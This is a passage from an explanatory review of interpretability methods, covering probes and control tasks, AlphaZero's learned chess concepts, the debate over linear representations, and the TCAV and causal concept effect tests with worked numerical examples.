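As a further check, McGrath and colleagues replaced the labels with random numbers, and the scores fell to zero everywhere. This result is reassuring, but the test is not very demanding, because if every position has its own random number, no probe, however powerful, can predict the numbers for new positions.

Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a harder test in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, because they worried that a powerful probe might learn the task by itself and use the activations only to identify the input. Their probes assigned each word in a sentence one of 45 parts of speech, based on the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018. In the control task, each word has a random tag that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so "dog" might always be number 7. A probe can succeed at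 this only by memorising each word's tag. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

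The three probes are equally good at identifying parts of speech, but the one with 1,000 hidden units could have achieved most of its accuracy by memorising. This is a good reason to use simple probes, as McGrath and colleagues did. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but they were more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which would help a probe to memorise. A concept is therefore not necessarily "in" the layer where a probe is most accurate.

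Two papers criticise control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb in English but gets only one label in a control task, so the task is unlike natural language and rewards pure memorising. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that one probe had the lowest selectivity of those compared, 19.8, although other tests suggested that it was the most selective. The paper attributes this mismatch to the assumption that success on a control task comes entirely from the probe. If the activations identify each word clearly, they also contribute to that success.

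Researchers still use the idea, and Barez and colleagues take high selectivity to indicate that the activations really encode the property. Recent control tasks often target a particular shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether activations from one point in a language model's written reasoning will work when researchers transplant them. Activations from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could do fairly well by detecting where they came from. One control shuffles the labels among activations from the same point, which preserves this shortcut but removes any other link between the activations and the labels. All 50 main probes outperformed this control.

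### AlphaZero's chess concepts

In a study of AlphaZero published in 2022, McGrath and colleagues tested far more concepts than this. They took positions from 100,000 human games in the ChessBase archive and removed duplicates. They trained each probe on between 50,000 and 100,000 positions. AlphaZero's own games changed as it improved, but using human games kept the test constant, so any change in a probe's score had to come from the network.

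Many of the concepts came from Stockfish 8, a chess program whose hand-written evaluation formula has separate terms for features such as material, mobility, king safety and threats. McGrath and colleagues added 116 more, such as whether a pawn is pinned to the king and whether the player to move can capture the opponent's queen. They trained a separate probe for each concept at each of the 20 layers, and repeated this at many points in a training run of a million steps. For each concept, they charted when in training and where in the network it becomes readable.

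For many concepts, scores stayed low in every layer until about 32,000 training steps. After that, they rose quickly across the early layers and levelled off, typically after layer 10. From 64,000 steps onwards, r² for Stockfish's total score was above 0.75 after ten layers, although the network had never been given human games or Stockfish's formula. The levelling off suggests that the network finishes computing these concepts about halfway through. The later layers may be used to select the move, or to compute something that was not on the list of tested concepts.

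Several concepts about pawns, however, were hard to read at any layer, perhaps because there are many pawns on the board and the L1 penalty makes a probe less likely to use information about all of them. The score for whether the opponent could give checkmate on the next move kept rising through the later layers. McGrath and colleagues infer that the network looks at least one move ahead without the tree search.

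McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where the probe for Stockfish's total score was furthest off. In 12 of them, the probe scored White's position much higher than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen, often halfway through an exchange of queens. Stockfish's formula can ignore this because the program searches deeper during exchanges. AlphaZero's search may stop in the middle of one, so its network has to account for the capture. This explanation is a hypothesis, but it illustrates how a probe can miss its target because the network computes something slightly different from the labelled concept.

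The same may be true of threats. As AlphaZero grew stronger, linear probes on its activations predicted Stockfish's "threats" score better at first and then worse. In the fully trained network, their accuracy peaked at an early layer and dropped sharply in later ones. AlphaZero probably did not stop detecting threats, since probes for simpler facts, such as whether it could capture the queen, did well. But Stockfish's score also depends on how much weight it gives each threat, and a stronger player might well weigh them differently. Alternatively, the later layers may discard the information once they have used it, or encode it in a way that a linear probe cannot read.

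McGrath and colleagues also compared concepts with AlphaZero's estimate of how the game will end, rather than with its activations. They fitted a formula that predicts this estimate from the difference between the two players' numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. The formula's weights show roughly how much each piece contributes to the estimate. By 128,000 training steps, the weights were close to the values beginners learn, in which a knight or bishop is worth about three pawns, a rook five and a queen nine. In a similar formula using terms from Stockfish's evaluation function, material was important early in training, while king safety, threats and mobility became important only from about 32,000 steps.

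AlphaZero's play followed a similar order. Before seeing the other results, Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of McGrath's co-authors, studied games between versions saved at different points in training. Kramnik thought the version from 16,000 steps misjudged material in complicated positions, whereas the one from 32,000 steps had a solid grasp of it. The 32,000-step version won all 100 of their games. He thought later versions improved mainly in king safety and in judging which attacks would succeed.

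AlphaZero did not follow the history of human chess, however. It began by giving all 20 possible first moves about the same probability and gradually narrowed them down, until the variety was equivalent to about seven equally likely moves. In recorded human games, the variety grew from the equivalent of 1.3 moves before 1800 to 3.7 at the end of the twentieth century. AlphaZero's training runs also differed in which moves they favored. In the Ruy Lopez, a well-known opening, some runs gave about 90% probability to a knight move for Black, while others gave about the same probability to a pawn move. But the concept charts were very similar when McGrath and colleagues repeated them on a second run, which suggests that the concepts depend more on the game than on the particular run.

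Nobody outside Google could verify these results directly, because the network is not public. Hammersborg and Strümke (2023), in *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents*, repeated the probing on Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program of the same design, trained by volunteers through self-play. They tested eight concepts at 12 points in training and obtained very similar charts. Leela's network learned to represent check first and threats to the queens soon afterwards.

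### Encoded but not used

A probe can find information that the network doesn't use. A possible example is Stockfish's "imbalance" term, which scores combinations of pieces such as the bishop pair. Probes could read it from AlphaZero's early layers but not from the last layer before the network splits into separate parts for choosing moves and evaluating the position. The term also had almost no weight in the formula that predicts AlphaZero's evaluation from concepts such as material and mobility. McGrath and colleagues conclude only that it plays no direct role in evaluation. Early layers might use it to compute something else, and its small weight could mean that it adds little once material and mobility are in the formula.

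Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, found clearer evidence by deliberately making a concept useless. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some of these networks only on pairs in which both sentences were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the answer. They then trained probes to tell past tense from present. In one design, the probe reached 82.8% accuracy on the network trained only on past-tense pairs and 82.9% on a network trained on ordinary sentences, compared with 50% for guessing.

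Much of this information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which other researchers had trained on large amounts of text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random vectors instead, accuracy in the same design fell to about 63%, but probes could still read tense equally well whether or not the task could use it. In an artificial task about strings of letters, they then inserted the letter "c" into half of the strings at random. The letter had no bearing on the answer, but probes still detected it far more often than chance. Smaller networks retained less of this irrelevant information. A large network has spare capacity, so it may keep much information that it doesn't need.

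These networks were small and of an older type, but the conclusion does not depend on their size. A successful probe does not show that a network relies on the concept. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) reports that in 2021 Elazar and colleagues removed properties from a model's activations and found no correlation between how well a probe could read a property and how much the model's performance depended on it.

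McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that a probe may also be detecting something that is only correlated with the human concept. A probe for the bishop pair, for example, may be detecting the stage of the game. Testing the probe on new positions does not solve this problem if the two are correlated in those positions as well.

### When a linear probe fails

A low score is just as hard to interpret. McGrath and colleagues give the example of 64 activations, one for each square, each of which is active when the opponent's queen is on its square and can be captured. Together, these activations contain all the information about whether the queen is under attack. But queens are attacked on some squares much more often than on others, so the L1 penalty may lead the probe to keep weights only for the common squares. There is also no value of r² between 0 and 1 at which a concept definitely becomes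 present.

The network may also encode the concept in a form that no linear probe can read. Suppose a layer represents the day of the week only as seven points in order around a circle. A linear probe could pick out the weekend, because a straight line can separate two neighbouring points from the other five. But no straight line separates Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other days, so a linear probe for that group would score poorly even though the layer specifies the day exactly.

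Real networks provide similar cases. According to Lee and colleagues, one type of network encodes a token's position in concentric shells, and several language models arrange numbers in a spiral. They also describe attempts to find a linear formula that turns a model's activations for one thing into those for a related thing. This worked for countries and their capitals but not for companies and their chief executives, although the models had learned both sets of facts well. Models seem more likely to represent a relation linearly when the related things often appear together in the training text.

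A linear probe may fail to recover a model's features even if the model represents them linearly, building its activations by adding up directions. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes linear representation from linear recovery and proves that there is a gap between what linear and non-linear methods can recover.

### The dispute over linearity

Lee and colleagues counted 11 new papers containing the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2023, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) judges the strong version of the hypothesis, that every feature is a direction, "almost certainly false" for the type of network behind today's language models, but adds that directions are good approximations for many of the features that people can interpret.

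Part of the dispute is about what "linear" means. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found the days of the week and the months of the year arranged in circles in two language models. They showed that models use such circles to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. This counts against the claim that one direction is enough for each concept. It is often cited against linearity more broadly, but Engels and colleagues call the circles linear in one sense, because a circle lies in a flat plane.

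It is also unclear how much of the circle is meaningful. Engels and colleagues thought points between two days might stand for times of day, since "early" and "late" shifted the activations slightly towards the neighbouring day. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this on Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta. Adding a clock time to a sentence moved the activations by at most 6 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" moved them about as far. Pushing the activations from one day towards the next hardly changed the hour the model predicted, but pushing them in a direction off the circle shifted it by one or two hours.

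They conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to form a ring. When they moved the activations steadily around the ring at an early layer, the model's behaviour changed little near each day and abruptly between days. The change was smoother at a late layer, where earlier researchers had run the same test. Seven separate states fit the evidence better than a continuous circle does, at least for days of the week, but this may not hold for quantities that are continuous.

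A concept can also be easy to read along a straight line while its activations follow a curve. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) gives the example of a quantity t that a network encodes as the three numbers

(t, cos t, sin t).

As t grows, the point traces a corkscrew. A linear probe can read t perfectly from the first number. But raising only that number to increase t would move the point off the corkscrew, to a place the network might never reach by itself. So even when a probe reads a concept perfectly, its direction may not be the right one for changing that concept.

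Numbers in language models may be a real case of this kind. *On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations* (2026) cites evidence that models use straight directions to compare numbers, although their representations of the numbers lie on a curve. If directions are enough for comparison, it is unclear what models use the rest of the curve for. Researchers have fewer tools for studying curves than for studying directions. *MAxBench* (2026), a test of methods for locating concepts, notes that current methods for fitting curves work only for concepts with a natural order, such as days and years, and not for concepts without one, such as "animals".

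*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes the hypothesis as a family of claims, and Lee and colleagues propose replacing it with narrower claims that evidence could refute. A researcher would have to specify the model, the layer, the concept, the set of inputs and the acceptable error, and say whether the concept is readable at that layer or the model uses it there. An example is "Layer 10 of this AlphaZero network linearly encodes Stockfish's total score, with an r² above 0.75 on positions from human games." This claim could be true of one training run and false of another, and it leaves open whether AlphaZero uses the score to choose a move.

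## Whether a model's decisions are sensitive to a concept: the TCAV test

A probe can detect "striped" in a classifier's activations even if stripes have no effect on whether it outputs the label "zebra". Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) measures whether the zebra score would rise or fall if the activations moved slightly in the "striped" direction. Kim and colleagues introduced the method together with concept activation vectors (CAVs) and intended it to be usable by people with little knowledge of machine learning. Users can test any concept they can illustrate with examples, even one that nobody considered when training the network, without changing the network.

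### From examples to a score

The researcher first trains a linear classifier to separate striped pictures from random ones by their activations at one layer. The resulting CAV, v, is a unit vector pointing towards the striped side of the boundary.

Next, the researcher takes photographs of the class in question, here zebras. For a photograph x, f(x) stands for its activations at the chosen layer. The remaining layers turn these activations into a zebra score, and h stands for the function they compute. The sensitivity of the zebra score to stripes is the directional derivative

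S(x) = [h(f(x) + εv) − h(f(x))] / ε, as ε shrinks towards 0,

which works out as

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v.

The gradient, ∇h, lists how fast the zebra score rises as each activation increases. The dot means multiplying each entry of the gradient by the matching entry of v and adding the results. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which S is above zero.

Suppose that a layer has only two activations and the CAV is (0.6, 0.8). Four zebra photographs might give these results:

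| Photograph | Gradient | Calculation | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0.5) | 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 | 1.0 |
| B | (0.2, −0.5) | 0.6 × 0.2 − 0.8 × 0.5 | −0.28 |
| C | (−0.5, 1) | −0.6 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1 | 0.5 |
| D | (0.3, 0.1) | 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.1 | 0.26 |

S is positive for three of the four photographs, so the TCAV score is 0.75. This means that a tiny step towards "striped" would raise the zebra score for three quarters of them. TCAV does not measure the share of the decision that stripes account for, though 0.75 is easy to misread that way.

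### Scores that arise by chance

Any two sets of pictures produce a CAV, even if both are random, and a meaningless CAV can get an extreme score. For example, in the last layer before the output, the zebra score is usually a weighted sum of the activations, so the gradient is the same for every photograph. S is then the same for every photograph too, so the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1, whatever the CAV represents.

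For this reason, Kim and colleagues trained the classifier many times, typically 500, with different random pictures each time. They used a t-test to check whether the average score differed from 0.5 by more than chance would explain. A meaningless arrow would average 0.5 because it is as likely to point one way as the other, and reversing it turns a score of 0.9 into 0.1. In slides for a talk on the method, they instead compare the scores with those of random concepts.

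In one layer of a picture classifier, "dotted" had a high score for zebras, and the test rejected that score. But the test can't detect badly chosen examples of the concept, because all 500 runs use the same ones. If every striped picture shows a shirt, the 500 scores may agree closely and still measure sensitivity to shirts instead of stripes.

A researcher can also replace the random pictures with examples of a related concept, which produces a relative CAV. With pictures of brown hair on one side and black hair on the other, the arrow points from black to brown. Swapping the two sets reverses the arrow, so a score of 0.75 for brown hair means 0.25 for black. Kim and colleagues used relative CAVs in many of their experiments. To compare three textures, for example, they trained a classifier to distinguish stripes from dots and mesh together. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural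 Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) points out that relative scores are best for finding which of several concepts matters most to a model, rather than whether any one of them matters at all.

### What the 2018 experiments found

Kim and colleagues first checked whether CAVs represented the intended concepts by using them to sort pictures that had not been used to train the classifier. When they sorted pictures of stripes by a "CEO" CAV, the top three were pinstripes, perhaps because chief executives wear pinstriped suits and ties. They also generated patterns that pushed the activations as far as possible along a CAV. The patterns for "knitted", "corgi" and "Siberian husky" roughly resembled those concepts.

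They then tested GoogLeNet and Inception V3, two picture classifiers widely used at the time. Stripes were important for the label "zebra", red for "fire engine" and huskies for "dogsled". These results were reassuring but predictable. More worryingly, the concept "female" was highly relevant to the label "apron", and the label "ping-pong ball" was sensitive to the race of people in the pictures, although nobody had trained the networks on gender or race. Earlier researchers had noticed the link between ping-pong balls and race, and TCAV measured it. The method also found that "arms" mattered more to the label "dumbbell" than the other concepts tested. This fitted an earlier finding that a picture generated to get the strongest "dumbbell" response from a network included an arm holding the dumbbell.

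Nobody knew for certain what these networks relied on, so agreement with expectations was the only check. For a better check, Kim and colleagues trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written at the bottom of each picture. They kept every caption correct for one network and replaced some or all of the captions with random words for the others. A network could learn to rely on the object, the caption or both. To find out which, they measured each network's accuracy on pictures without captions. If accuracy stayed high, the network must have learned to recognise the object.

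For cabs, accuracy without captions and the TCAV score for the object were both high in all four networks. For cucumbers, networks trained with noisier captions had higher accuracy without captions, and the TCAV score for the object rose with accuracy. This is the best evidence in the 2018 paper that the method measures what it is supposed to. Kim and colleagues rightly call the ground truth approximate. High accuracy without captions shows that the network can classify an image from the object alone, but a caption might still influence the network when there is one.

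In a smaller experiment, researchers tricked a network into labelling two kinds of picture "zebra" with at least 99% confidence. One kind was essentially random noise, and the other was a photograph of something else with changes too faint to see. The TCAV scores for these pictures were distributed differently from those for real zebras. The researchers suggested that unusual scores could warn of such attacks, though they did not build a defence.

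### The comparison with saliency maps

The main alternative at the time was the saliency map, which highlights the pixels that most affect a label's score. Each map covers only one picture, so someone who wants to know whether ears matter for the label "cat" has to look at many maps and form an impression. They also can't use the maps to test a concept directly.

Kim and colleagues used the captioned pictures to test how well people do this. They recruited 50 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each person saw maps for only one network, either the one trained with correct captions or the one trained with random captions. Each person did six tasks, which covered three objects and two kinds of saliency map. In each task, they looked at four pictures with their maps, then rated how important the object and the caption were to the network and how confident they were.

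Participants who saw the maps correctly identified the more important concept only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Whenever one of the two kinds of map led participants to the right answer, the other did not.

The 2018 paper describes an experiment with saliency maps only. It compares what people concluded from the maps with the TCAV scores, so it does not test whether people do better with TCAV. Yeh and colleagues later write that participants "were almost always able to predict the correct model source" from TCAV scores. That may well be true, since a bar chart with a higher bar for "object" than for "caption" would presumably be easy to read, but the published experiment does not support it.

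Some evidence suggests that people do not always find concepts easy to work with. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2022) asked 125 people to mark which concepts were present in a picture, then used a weighted list of concepts to work out which of four labels the answers pointed to. With eight concepts, the answers led to the model's actual label 64.8% of the time. People who saw only ten example pictures for each label managed 60.0%, and they needed less time. Participants recognised 71.7% of the concepts in a picture when they had eight to consider, but 56.8% when they had 32. These explanations were weighted lists, not TCAV scores, and the participants were not experts in the subject of the pictures.

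### The eye-disease classifier

The 2018 paper's medical example was a network that graded diabetic retinopathy, a treatable eye disease that can cause blindness, from photographs of the back of the eye. Doctors assign grades from 0, for no disease, to 4 by looking for signs such as tiny bulges in the blood vessels or scars from laser treatment. Kim and colleagues treated these signs as concepts and consulted a doctor about the results.

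For grade 4, the TCAV scores were high for signs doctors use and low for one they do not. For grade 1, the score was high for the right sign, but also for a kind of aneurysm that indicates a more severe grade. The network often mistook grade 1 for grade 2, which fits this result. The doctor wanted the network to give these aneurysms less weight for grade 1.

This illustrates the method's purpose well, since a doctor could understand the result and suggest a correction without knowing anything about activations. It is weaker as evidence that the aneurysms caused the mistakes, because Kim and colleagues did not report making the correction and checking whether the mistakes became less common.

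Researchers in other fields soon took up the method and its variants. Yeh and colleagues list studies which found that the texture of cell nuclei was relevant to a network that detected tumours in lymph nodes, and that the eye of the storm was important to one that recognised Category 4 cyclones.

### What the score leaves out

The TCAV score depends only on whether each S is positive or negative. Four photographs with S values of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and −5 have a score of 0.75, the same as the four in the table above, although their average is −1.175. A concept that barely affects a label can therefore get a higher score than one that affects it strongly. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this and say that a different measure could account for the size of S. They chose the share of positive values because it is easy to interpret for a whole class.

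A related problem is that S describes only a very small step, and averaging S would not solve this. Suppose a network's zebra score rises with the amount of striping up to a point and then levels off. For a zebra with very clear stripes, S is zero, so the photograph counts as one where stripes do not help, even though the same animal would score much lower without them. Jessica Schrouff and colleagues, including Kim, proposed a remedy in 2021, which Yeh and colleagues describe. Schrouff's group starts from activations with the concept removed and adds up the sensitivity along the whole path to the actual activations. The total includes the earlier rise and takes the size of the sensitivity into account. But the researcher has to decide what activations without the concept would look like.

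A high score also does not show what else the network relies on. Yeh and colleagues give the example of a model that receives a row of random ones and zeros and reports whether the number of ones is odd. Someone who knows every digit but the last can only guess the model's answer. Similarly, a researcher could test many relevant concepts and miss the one that determines the output. Yeh and colleagues recommend checking how well the tested concepts together predict the model's output.

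### Which concept the examples represent

Freiesleben's example of a collection in which only the basketballs are orange applies to TCAV. If the CAV stands for "orange", a high score could mean that the network associates orange with the label "basketball court", but a researcher would report that it recognises the ball. Freiesleben bases this point on Räz (2023), *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, which argues that a set of examples is only a small part of what a concept applies to, and that many concepts fit the same small part. Räz grants that TCAV is better placed than some other methods, because users can in principle add as many examples as they like, and make them as varied as they like. But adding examples only reduces the number of concepts that fit.

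The obvious fix is to choose the pictures more carefully. Adding pumpkins and oranges to the counterexamples, and a few grey basketballs to the examples, would stop the classifier from relying on colour. Researchers can check whether such changes are necessary by sorting new pictures by the CAV, since pumpkins near the top would show that it is picking up colour. Both steps depend on someone thinking of colour, and it would be harder to think of the camera angle or a texture that people do not notice.

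Räz also suggests that researchers look for the same concept using several methods with different weaknesses. Biologists have summed up this approach as "truth is at the intersection of independent lies". Agreement between the methods would raise confidence but would not prove anything, since they might all share a flaw. Researchers could also test their methods on artificial data with labels for the intermediate concepts as well as the final answers.

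In some fields, good examples are easy to make. *TPCAV*, a recent adaptation of the method to networks that take DNA sequences as input, lets researchers represent a motif, a short recurring DNA pattern, by inserting it into a collection of sequences. They can vary the surrounding DNA as much as they like. They can also define a concept by the kind of region a sequence comes from, such as promoters, where the reading of a gene begins. TPCAV uses principal component analysis, a standard technique, to redescribe the activations along uncorrelated axes.

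### Different examples, different directions

Ideally, two people who collected separate pictures for the same concept would get similar CAVs. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this on a network that recognises scenes such as bedrooms and cornfields. They took 32 concepts found in two picture collections, ADE20k and Pascal, and trained a CAV for each concept on each collection. They compared each concept's two CAVs by cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

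The average was below 0.1. The value for "ceiling" was 0.267, for "bag" 0.006 and for "rock" slightly negative. An average this low means the arrows were typically almost at right angles, as two random arrows in a space with hundreds of dimensions would be. Yet the classifiers were mostly good at recognising the concepts in pictures from their own collection. The researchers suspect the cause is a difference in what the collections contain. Dogs, for instance, appear in 12% of the Pascal pictures and 0.5% of those from ADE20k.

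This is a serious problem for the idea that a CAV is the network's one direction for a concept. The result does not show how often TCAV scores would change, because Ramaswamy and colleagues compared the CAVs, not the scores. They did find that the two datasets led to different conclusions with a simpler method, which fits a formula that predicts the network's label from the concepts people marked in each picture. The most important concepts for "hockey arena" included the grandstand, the goal and the ice rink with ADE20k, but were "plaything" and "road" with Pascal.

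They advise choosing examples that resemble the network's training data. This is sensible, but it makes the method less appealing, since a few dozen pictures from a search engine may not qualify. They also advise against using concepts that are harder to learn than the label they are meant to explain. In their tests, toilets, showers and bathtubs were each harder for a classifier to recognise than bathrooms, though they seem natural concepts for explaining that label. A network might therefore identify a bathroom by other means, and detect the bathtub less reliably or not at all.

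### Conflicts between layers

A researcher also has to choose a layer, and the choice can change the answer. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) asked whether CAVs from two layers could be equivalent, meaning that moving the activations along the earlier layer's CAV would have the same effect on the later layer as moving its activations along its own CAV. They proved that this can hold for every input only if the layers in between compute a linear function, possibly plus a function that repeats each time its input moves by the first CAV. Real networks are very unlikely to satisfy this. In an image classifier, the two "striped" CAVs they compared were more alike than random vectors, but even a computer search for the best match did not produce equivalent CAVs.

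They also found that scores can conflict between layers. They trained a network on artificial pictures containing simple shapes of various colours and textures. For the label "solid red square", the score at one layer suggested that a cross counted in favour, and the score at another suggested that it counted against. In both layers the classifier recognised crosses with over 93% accuracy. In a network trained on ordinary photographs, the test at a late layer found that stripes raised the score for "tiger", while tests at earlier layers found no significant influence.

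To measure how common this is, Nicolson and colleagues calculated

consistency = |2 × (share of layers above the baseline − 0.5)|,

which is 1 if all layers agree on the direction of the influence and 0 if they are evenly split. If six of eight layers are above the baseline, it is 0.5. The average was 0.84 for the artificial pictures and 0.87 for the photographs, and 23% and 14% of cases scored 0.5 or less. So layers usually agree, but a researcher who tests only one has no way of knowing whether it is typical. Nicolson and colleagues recommend testing several. They suspect that different layers represent different aspects of a concept, in which case conflicting scores may all be correct answers to slightly different questions.

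### Entangled concepts

Concepts that occur together tend to have similar CAVs. Yeh and colleagues describe a model that uses only an animal's colour. If 90% of the cats in a collection are white and 90% of the dogs are black, the CAV for "cat" will be close to the one for "white", and TCAV may indicate that the model is sensitive to "cat". Yeh and colleagues, who include Kim, state that TCAV captures an association between a concept and a prediction, not a causal relationship.

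Nicolson and colleagues produced this effect deliberately. In one version of their artificial pictures, any shape could be any colour, and in another only triangles could be red. They then tested the label "striped triangle". "Striped" and "triangle" had high scores across several layers in both versions, but "red" did only in the second. The network recognised all 2,374 pictures with striped triangles in the test set, so they think it probably did not use red and call the high score misleading. This is plausible, but perfect accuracy does not prove it, because red is a reliable sign of a triangle in the second version and a network could use it as extra evidence without making a mistake. Changing only the colour in the pictures would show whether the network uses it.

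Concepts that exclude each other are also entangled. Each shape had only one colour, and the CAV for "red" pointed partly away from those for "blue" and "green", so it also represented "not blue" and "not green". A CAV can also encode position, such as "striped on the left" if the stripes in the examples are always on that side. Nicolson and colleagues used this to make separate CAVs for stripes on each side. They found that a network trained to find striped triangles on the left was sensitive to stripes on the left, but they detected no sensitivity to stripes on the right.

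They also tried the method on a realistic task, detecting melanoma in photographs of skin. Experts had labelled the photographs for signs such as regular and irregular blood vessels. The classifiers for these signs were only 50–65% accurate, barely better than guessing, when random photographs were used for contrast. Accuracy rose to 60–75% when the contrasting photographs lacked the sign. The TCAV scores looked convincing because they mostly agreed across layers and because irregular features, which worry doctors, had high scores for melanoma.

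But the CAVs themselves were suspect. The CAV for regular blood vessels was more similar to the CAV for *irregular* blood vessels than to any other, probably because both used the same photographs for contrast. From the scores alone, Nicolson and colleagues could have reported that the network reasons much like a dermatologist. Instead, they concluded that the CAVs did not represent the signs they were named after and that nobody should interpret the scores.

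### A different way to find the direction

Several of these problems come from using a classifier. One way to reduce the influence of the random pictures is to leave them out. In their survey *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023) mention a study of abusive language that averaged the activations of the concept's examples. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025) keep the contrasting examples but subtract their average activations from those of the concept's examples. They argue that a classifier finds the direction that best separates the two sets, which may differ from the direction in which the concept moves the activations.

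Suppose, for example, that two pictures without a concept have activations (0, 0) and (2, 2), and that adding the concept changes them to (1, 0) and (3, 2). The concept increases the first activation by 1 and leaves the second alone, so its true direction is (1, 0). But the first activation separates the two sets poorly, because it is 0 or 2 without the concept and 1 or 3 with it. The first activation minus the second separates them perfectly, because it is always 0 without the concept and 1 with it. A classifier will therefore choose the direction (1, −1). Subtracting the average activations without the concept from the average with it gives (2, 1) − (1, 1) = (1, 0), which is the true direction.

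If a label's score equals the second activation, adding the concept doesn't change the score. But S is about −0.7 along the classifier's direction, which wrongly suggests that the concept counts against the label. S is correctly 0 along the difference of the averages. The example may also help explain why Ramaswamy and colleagues found accurate classifiers with such different directions, since each classifier has to cancel out whatever else varies in its own collection.

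Pahde and colleagues tested this by adding a concept to a picture, such as a timestamp on a photograph of skin, and recording how the activations changed. The difference of the averages was closer to the true change than the classifier's direction was at all 13 layers they examined, in each of three image collections. They also trained networks on cartoon birds whose species depended on one body part, such as the beak, while the other parts varied at random. The networks had to use that part, so its TCAV score should have been as far from 0.5 as possible. The score was that far from 0.5 in all three networks for which they present the main results when they used the difference of the averages, but it fell short in two of them when they used the classifier's direction.

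The new direction is worse than a classifier for deciding whether a concept is present in a picture, and Pahde and colleagues recommend classifiers for that. It also doesn't separate basketballs from the color orange if they are the only orange things in the collection, because the average of the basketball examples will still be more orange than the average of the rest. Pahde and colleagues leave the separation of correlated concepts to future work.

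They also used the directions to correct networks. They added timestamps to 1% of the melanoma photographs in a training set, so that a network could learn to treat a timestamp as a sign of cancer. They then trained it further with a penalty for sensitivity to the timestamp direction, equal to the square of S. In one network, accuracy on test photographs that all had timestamps was 28% before the correction. This accuracy rose to between 30% and 37% with directions from four kinds of classifier and to 69% with the difference of the averages, while accuracy on photographs without timestamps fell from 82% to 80%. The advantage of using the difference of the averages was much smaller in some other networks. It almost disappeared for sticking plasters, which appear in some of the original photographs, perhaps because the plasters had misled the networks less to begin with.

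## Whether a concept causes what a model does

Suppose most training photographs of bicycles also show a car. A network could learn to recognise bicycles by their frames and wheels and ignore the cars. But concepts that occur together tend to have similar CAVs, so TCAV might still give "car" a high score for the label "bicycle". That score would be correct as a measure of sensitivity, because moving the network's activations in the direction of the "car" CAV raises its bicycle score, but it wouldn't show that the network uses cars to recognise bicycles. A better test is to edit the cars out of the photographs and see whether the network's bicycle score changes.

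### Switching a concept on and off

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, turned this test into a definition. If f(I) is the network's score for a picture I, the causal concept effect of a concept C is

CaCE = E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)].

E is an average over pictures, and do(C = 1) means making the concept present in a picture without changing anything else. This differs from selecting pictures that already contain the concept.

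In the simplest experiment by Goyal and colleagues, every picture shows one bar, which is horizontal or vertical and red or green, and a network has to identify the orientation. Suppose that there are equally many horizontal and vertical bars, and that 90% of the horizontal bars are red and 90% of the vertical bars are green. If a network outputs 1 for every horizontal bar and 0 for every vertical one, recolouring a bar never changes the output, so the causal concept effect of colour is 0. The output still averages 0.9 on red bars and 0.1 on green ones, and this difference of 0.8 could be mistaken for an effect of colour. When Goyal and colleagues trained a network on bars in these proportions, the causal concept effect of colour was 0, while its TCAV score was 1.0.

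They repeated the experiment with other proportions:

| Horizontal bars that are red | Vertical bars that are red | Causal concept effect | Difference without intervention | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| 99% | 50% | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| 98% | 2% | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The networks did rely on colour when it was an almost perfect guide to orientation. The TCAV score was 1.0 both in this case and in the 90% case, so TCAV could not distinguish them. Kim also co-authored this study.

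Recolouring a bar is easy because the experimenters draw the pictures. Measuring the effect of "male" on the label "doctor" would require replacing each man in a photograph with a woman in the same clothes and pose. Goyal and colleagues approximated such changes with a generative model, a network that produces a picture from a class label, a concept label and a list of numbers that determine everything else. Changing only the concept label gives a matched pair of pictures.

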